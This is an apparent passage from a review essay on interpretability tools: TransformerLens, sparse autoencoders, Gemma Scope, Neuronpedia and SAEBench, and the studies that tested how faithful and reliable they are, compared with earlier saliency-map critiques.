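TransformerLens began with models like GPT-2, and its project page still describes it as a library for "GPT-2 Style language models". An older tutorial, TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, offered more than 40 of them. Developers had to rewrite each new type of model to fit the library's code. Larson (2026) admits in *TransformerLens 3.0* that support for new models therefore lagged behind the field. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, wraps the original model code instead and supports 48 architectures, compared with about two dozen model families in version 2.0.

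Interpretability research concentrated on weaker models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers and recorded the MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge) score of the largest open model in each. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40%, even though much better open models had become available. The researchers suggest that engineering difficulties, which their own software is meant to solve, may be partly responsible.

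These figures don't show that TransformerLens caused the concentration. Small models take little compute to run, and Nanda recommended them to newcomers for that reason. Results on GPT-2 small are also easier to compare with earlier ones, and Miller and colleagues call the circuit for the names task the most studied in any language model. Comparing papers that used different libraries on similar hardware would help separate these causes. By 2026, Zhang and colleagues were testing attribution patching on models with up to 32 billion parameters, so the early concentration on GPT-2 hasn't been permanent.

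### Weights that changed on loading

Until version 3.0, TransformerLens also altered a model's weights by default when loading it. It merged the scaling in each normalization step into the next layer and subtracted averages from several sets of weights. These changes leave the model's predictions the same, except for rounding errors, but change its internal values. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 become 2, 0 and −2. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so they stay the same, as does any score based on those differences.

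The old default centered the logits for a good reason. TransformerLens' *HookedTransformer* page explains that centering makes users less likely to be misled by a part of the model that raises every logit equally. But a user who compared raw logits or activations with those from the original model would have found differences that the experiment didn't cause.

Version 3.0 of TransformerLens keeps a model's original weights unless the user turns on compatibility mode, which alters them as the old loader did. According to the documentation page *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, most code written for the old loader assumes altered weights, and direct logit attribution, which divides the output logits among the model's parts, gives wrong results on the original ones. A researcher who moves an old analysis to the new loader therefore has to turn compatibility mode on.

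Rounding errors matter more in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. A tiny error can change which sub-networks receive a token, and TransformerLens' *Special Cases* page recommends leaving the weights of these models unaltered.

### What carried over from the saliency debates

Researchers who study activations knew about the problems with saliency maps. Makelov and colleagues cite the randomization tests by Adebayo and colleagues as an earlier example of an interpretability illusion, and Miller and colleagues take their view of faithfulness partly from Jacovi and Goldberg. Criticism also came sooner than it had for saliency maps. Zhang and Nanda published their comparison about a year after TransformerLens appeared, whereas guided backpropagation had been public for four years before the randomization tests. Nanda, who created TransformerLens, also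 helped write the papers on AtP\* and misleading directions.

It is harder to tell whether this early criticism changed what most researchers do. Six of the seven studies that Miller and colleagues compared came out before Zhang and Nanda made their recommendations, so that comparison can't answer the question. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 paper follows the main advice, using contrasting prompts and the logit difference as its score, but it is about patching methods, so its authors were especially likely to know the advice. Sawant and Krejčí present mechanistic interpretability as a response to the limits of methods such as SHAP and Grad-CAM, but they didn't formally assess the quality of the studies they reviewed. A count like Mainali and Weber's, of how many papers repeat a patching result with a second kind of corruption or replacement, would be more informative.

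Shared benchmarks may help standardize practice. Zhang and colleagues cite several that compare how well methods locate the parts responsible for a behavior, including the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025). They also warn that accurate estimates for single parts don't guarantee a faithful circuit, because parts can interact when a researcher removes many of them together. As the compiled networks showed, a good method can also fail a benchmark if the answer key is based on a different replacement from the one the method uses.

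## Shared sparse autoencoders and the tests that followed

Activation patching shows what happens when a researcher changes an activation, but the researcher still has to choose which one. Single neurons are often a poor choice because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Since 2023, many researchers have instead used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few learned directions. Researchers call each direction a feature, so in this section the word no longer means a part of the input.

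### How an SAE finds and labels features

An SAE turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $z$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

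$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 features to rewrite activations of 2,304 numbers from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Between 80 and 320 features were active at a time.

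Suppose an activation is $(4, 3)$ and the SAE has three directions: $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$. The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly by using the first two at strengths 4 and 3, for a total of 7, or the third alone at strength 5. Training penalises the total strength, so it favours the single feature. The loss does not depend on whether the model itself treats $(4, 3)$ as one thing or two.

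Later designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ strongest features for each activation, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for every feature.

The features come without names. To label one, software collects the texts that activate it most and asks a language model what they have in common. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 texts per feature. GPT-4o-mini then used the label to predict which of 100 other texts activated the feature. Half of them did, and the share of correct predictions is the feature's interpretability score. A high score means the label predicts when the feature is active, but the model being studied may not use the feature for anything.

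### What four tools made cheap

Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor to train each SAE. SAELens, a library that Joseph Bloom started in 2024, reduces the programming by providing training code for the main SAE designs and loading a trained SAE with one line of code. An earlier library, dictionary_learning, dates to 2023, according to the references of *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025).

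In August 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, which researchers could use without training them. Training the collection took more than a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, so few university groups could have made their own.

Neuronpedia, a website created by Johnny Lin, provides labels for features so that users don't have to write their own. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reproduces some of its feature pages. A page highlights the words that most activate the feature and lists the next tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. A visitor can find a labelled feature for a concept in seconds without seeing how well the label performed in tests.

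circuit-tracer, which members of Anthropic's fellows program released in May 2025, draws graphs of how features affect one another. It uses transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input. The weight of an arrow is the strength of one feature multiplied by its direct effect on the next, with the attention weights held fixed. This has the same form as gradient times input. The graph can't explain why the model attended to a particular word, because the method treats attention as given. Users can test an arrow by changing the first feature and running the model again.

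### SAEs on transformers with random weights

In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues gave SAEs much the same test that Adebayo and colleagues had given saliency maps (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). They took open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the weights with random numbers. They then trained new SAEs on the resulting activations and had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE.

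They scored each label by showing the language model texts with some words marked and asking whether the marks fitted the label. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. A control in which each word got a new random embedding every time it appeared scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest Pythia models. This fits a 2023 result from Anthropic, whose researchers found that the scores separated trained from random weights in small, one-layer transformers.

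A random transformer's activations still depend on the words in its input. An SAE can therefore find a feature for the word "percent", and a language model can label it correctly, even though the transformer has learned nothing. To check this, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, which suggests more abstract features, but stayed low in the random models.

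The trained models' features did differ from the random ones, but the standard score didn't reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues object to treating a high average score as proof that an SAE has found what the model learned. Such a score is roughly as weak as evidence of faithfulness as a bird-shaped saliency map. They don't claim that SAEs fail on trained models.

### SAEs with random parts

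Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random instead. In one baseline, they froze the feature directions at their random starting values and trained the rest of the SAE. In another, they froze the encoder weights at random values, so training could change only the point at which each feature activated and what it added to the output. In a third, called "soft-frozen", they let the feature directions move but kept their cosine similarity to the starting values at 0.8 or more.

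The baselines look nearly even with fully trained SAEs in the headline results. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on an editing test. The editing test tries to make the model say, for example, that Paris is in Japan while still saying that people in Paris speak French.

The close results come mostly from the soft-frozen version, and the directions in that version are much less random than the name suggests. With a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point, a direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 to some useful direction at right angles to it. Two random directions among 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Soft-frozen SAEs can therefore learn a good deal, and the fully frozen ones did worse:

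| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen directions | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance rebuilt (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing facts (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Concept detection is the exception. In one setting, an SAE with completely random directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that some of the tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance, and the test then uses labelled examples to pick the best one. The test is therefore a weak measure of what the SAE learned.

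They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. Each activation had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 of those features. When all the features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which applies its limit to a whole batch of activations at once, recovered only three, but its reconstructions still explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common features.

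Real activations may not be sums of independent features, so these percentages don't transfer to language models. But the artificial test shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well from the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of the method.

### Different runs and different sizes

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether an SAE's features are an inventory of the model's concepts, as someone browsing Neuronpedia could easily assume. They trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, then paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder weights both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

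Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on a layer of the smallest Pythia model tested, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had good labels, so a single run misses features that a person would find meaningful.

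SAEs trained with the older penalty on total activation strength agreed more across runs than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% agreement across runs for smaller SAEs of the older kind. Agreement also increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries.

Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same random seed, which users of the ready-made collection could hardly have noticed. Another group had matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose think this result probably depended on the shared seed. The seed's effect resembles that of a default baseline in Captum, except that users can't change the seed of an SAE that someone else has already trained.

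Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching, and measuring whether the smaller one then rebuilt the activations better. If it did, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. For GPT-2 small, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE had no close match in an SAE with 768 features. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". On texts that activated it, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

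Larger SAEs aren't always better, because they can also merge concepts that smaller ones keep separate. Imagine a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE may learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. An SAE with room for nine can learn one feature for each combination, such as "blue square", and then needs only one feature per object. This lowers the penalty, as it did for $(4, 3)$ above.

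Leask and colleagues looked for such mergers by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and German. A language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. But the parts leave out a lot, since the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

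Both papers conclude that no single dictionary lists the model's true features. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's features as one useful way to divide up the activations, and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size of the SAE to suit the task. This advice is reasonable for a researcher who only wants a working description of some activations. But the papers' conclusion undermines safety arguments that depend on a complete list of features, such as the claim that a model has no feature for deception because nobody found one.

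### Comparisons with simple probes

If SAE features are closer to the concepts a model uses, they should make it easier to detect those concepts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) with probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and used Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma-2-9B.

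Their comparison simulated someone choosing among several methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its result on separate test data. They did this once with five ordinary methods, such as logistic regression on the raw activations, and once with SAE probes added. With plenty of data, SAE probes did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average test performance, mostly because it created another chance to pick the wrong method.

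The researchers expected SAEs to help more when data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, but found no average improvement in any of these conditions. When the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language, the SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One SAE probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a feature labelled as scientific equipment and materials. The labels made it possible to drop irrelevant features, which helped on that task.

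Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, two of the five researchers, had also helped make Gemma Scope. In March 2025, seven months after releasing Gemma Scope, their team at Google DeepMind published negative results of its own in a post by Lewis Smith and colleagues. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. Ordinary linear probes did better than probes on SAE features, especially on the unfamiliar requests. The team announced that it would make basic SAE research a lower priority.

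### Comparisons on steering

Researchers also steer a model by adding a feature's direction to its activations, so that it writes about baseball, for example. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. The concepts were Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features, so each SAE feature had to detect or produce what its own label described.

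The simplest rival was the difference in means. It needs some texts that contain the concept and some that don't, and takes

$$w = \bar{x}_{\text{with}} - \bar{x}_{\text{without}}$$

where the bars stand for average activations. Detection scores in the next table are the probability of ranking a text with the concept above one without it, so chance is 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The harmonic mean of the three is zero if any one of them is zero.

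| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows separate the SAE's performance from the quality of its labels. When the researchers ignored Neuronpedia's label and picked the feature that best fitted labelled examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAE's low score therefore came mostly from labels that described their features poorly, and a user who searched Neuronpedia for a concept would have got the worse result. Wu and colleagues also partly blame the labels, which they say often describe single words and miss broader ideas. But counting words did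 almost as well as the better SAE feature (0.914), so the detection task was not very demanding.

Better feature selection did not improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that the original test was unfair to SAEs. They labelled features using tags that people had added to Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches for each forum, and chose a steering strength for each feature. Steering then came close to LoRA's published score on several forums, though it remained below prompting.

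Jørgensen and Hansen had chosen the concepts that their SAE handled best, while Wu and colleagues had sampled theirs. Even with Neuronpedia's original labels, the selected features steered better than random ones, so part of the gain came from selection. The reply shows that an SAE contains some features that steer well, but that doesn't help much if you need a particular concept and the SAE has no good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it mainly useful in research, as a causal check on whether a label is right.

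### Searching for unknown concepts

Prompting and the difference in means both require someone to name the concept first, while an SAE does not. Kenny Peng and colleagues based their defence of SAEs on this difference in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites. They argue that SAEs do worse than these other methods when the user already knows what to look for, but are useful when the user wants suggestions. Some of the same researchers had used SAEs to generate hypotheses from collections of text, for example about what makes people click on a headline. A person can then test each hypothesis without trusting the SAE.

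The distinction fits most of the results. The studies by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues both started with known concepts, and features that differ from run to run can still be good suggestions. However, there is some evidence against the defence. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to look for mislabelled data and misleading patterns in their datasets. The SAEs found some, but simple methods without SAEs found similar problems.

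To be useful, a search also has to find rare things, since people tend to know about the common ones already. SAEs recovered hardly any rare features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found a related weakness in TopK SAEs for GPT-2. They paraphrased texts and measured how often a feature active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. For rare features, those active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, this rate fell on average from 0.645 to 0.497 as $k$ rose from 32 to 128. Dictionary size made little difference.

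Features can disappear when a text is paraphrased because TopK keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring ones. Suppose $k$ is 2 and three features score 5.0, 2.01 and 2.00. A small change in wording can swap the last two, removing the second feature even though its score has barely changed. In the SAEs that Huang and colleagues tested, features closest to the cutoff disappeared after 94.1% of paraphrases, and those farthest from it after 0.6%. Increasing $k$ improved reconstruction accuracy, the usual measure for choosing $k$, but made rare features less reliable. Adding a training term that keeps active features ranked above the nearest inactive ones raised the rare features' reliability score by 8.83 percentage points, with little loss elsewhere.

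### SAEBench and its audit

By late 2024, researchers had proposed many SAE designs and mostly judged them by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of features. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made eight kinds of test runnable from one script and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Anyone can browse the results on Neuronpedia.

One test checks for feature absorption. A feature for words that start with S may respond to 95% of them and miss the rest, because more specific features respond to those words instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this, since it is lower when only the specific feature is active than when both the specific and general features are. A user who reads the label "starts with S" will not expect the gaps.

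Matryoshka SAEs, which learn small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, were slightly worse than other designs at reconstructing activations but clearly better at separating concepts. Researchers who relied on reconstruction, the usual measure, would therefore have rejected what may be a better design. Karvonen and colleagues also report that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks.

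In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) then audited the benchmark, which he had helped create. He ran six of its tests five times each on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. In one setting of Targeted Probe Perturbation, which tests whether removing a concept's features leaves other concepts alone, the average score was 0.094. Two SAEs would have to differ by at least 0.083 on a single run for the difference to be meaningful.

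Chanin also tested SAEs saved at several points during training. In some settings, this test and another called Spurious Correlation Removal gave lower scores the longer an SAE had trained, which would make an untrained SAE the best one. He advises against using either. When he compared four similar variants of one design, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished them, and four of those measured how well the SAE rebuilt activations. On several others, a different variant scored best in each of three training runs, so some published improvements in SAE design may be due to chance.

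The most reliable test in the audit gave nearly the same score every time. It was a version of concept detection that SAEBench added after publication, using the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. The editing test was about as consistent on one of its measures, but the soft-frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues matched trained ones on that test, so a test with repeatable scores can still give a good score to an SAE that has learned little.

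### How this compares with saliency maps

Criticism of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came much faster than criticism of guided backpropagation, which was published in 2014 and failed the randomization tests in 2018. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, one of the first papers to apply SAEs to language models, appeared in September 2023. A year later, Maheep Chaudhary and Atticus Geiger reported that public SAEs for GPT-2 separated geographic facts less well than ordinary neurons did.

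| | Guided backpropagation | SAEs for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Early paper | 2014 | September 2023 |
| First failed test | 2018 | September 2024 |
| Time between them | About four years | About one year |
| Failed test with random weights | 2018 | January 2025 |

The gap depends a little on the starting point, since the first saliency maps of this kind date from 2013 and some SAE work from 2022. More people also worked on interpretability in 2024 than in 2015, so we would expect quicker criticism anyway. But the earlier episode seems to have helped directly, since Heap and colleagues cite the work of Adebayo and colleagues as the model for their test.

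People who made the tools ran many of the tests. The makers of Gemma Scope helped test whether its SAEs were useful, and Chanin works at Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia. Two of Leask's colleagues, including Bloom, also worked there. Other testers had rival methods. Zhengxuan Wu and Geiger had developed tools for patching directions, and ReFT-r1 did well on a benchmark that its creators designed. In the saliency debate, the people who defended a method against the tests had often helped create it, but several of the harshest results on SAEs came from people with a stake in them, which makes those results harder to dismiss.

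Shared tools made nearly all of this work possible. Kantamneni and colleagues took their SAEs from Gemma Scope. Wu and colleagues did too, and took their list of concepts from Neuronpedia. Korznikov and colleagues trained their own SAEs with dictionary_learning and scored them with parts of SAEBench. Public code had also helped the critics of saliency maps, but SAE researchers could download trained SAEs and test the same ones other people were using. Wu and colleagues published their comparison only five months after Gemma Scope came out.

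It is less clear how far practice has changed. DeepMind's decision to give SAE research a lower priority is the clearest case of a group acting on negative results about its own tools. In December 2025, the team said it would judge interpretability work more by progress on concrete tasks. But Google DeepMind continued to supply SAEs, and the same month it released Gemma Scope 2, a larger collection for its newer Gemma 3 models.

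Other researchers still use the 2024 collection. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, patched groups of features from Gemma Scope and its counterpart for Llama models. They calculated the feature strengths in two ways and tested whether both versions of a patch changed the model's answer from "is" to "are", or the reverse. The result depended on how they equalised the patches. When both patches had the same overall size, the second version failed to produce 11 of the 175 changes that the first produced, and it produced one that the first did not. When both shifted the model's output probabilities by the same amount, the two versions led to the same answer in all 304 cases.

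Such papers test the tools more carefully than most users of SHAP or Grad-CAM do, but they are papers about methods. Random baselines in papers that use SAEs to explain something else would be a better sign of change. Korznikov and colleagues published their baselines as a standard check in February 2026, but running them requires training extra SAEs, which researchers who download Gemma Scope want to avoid.
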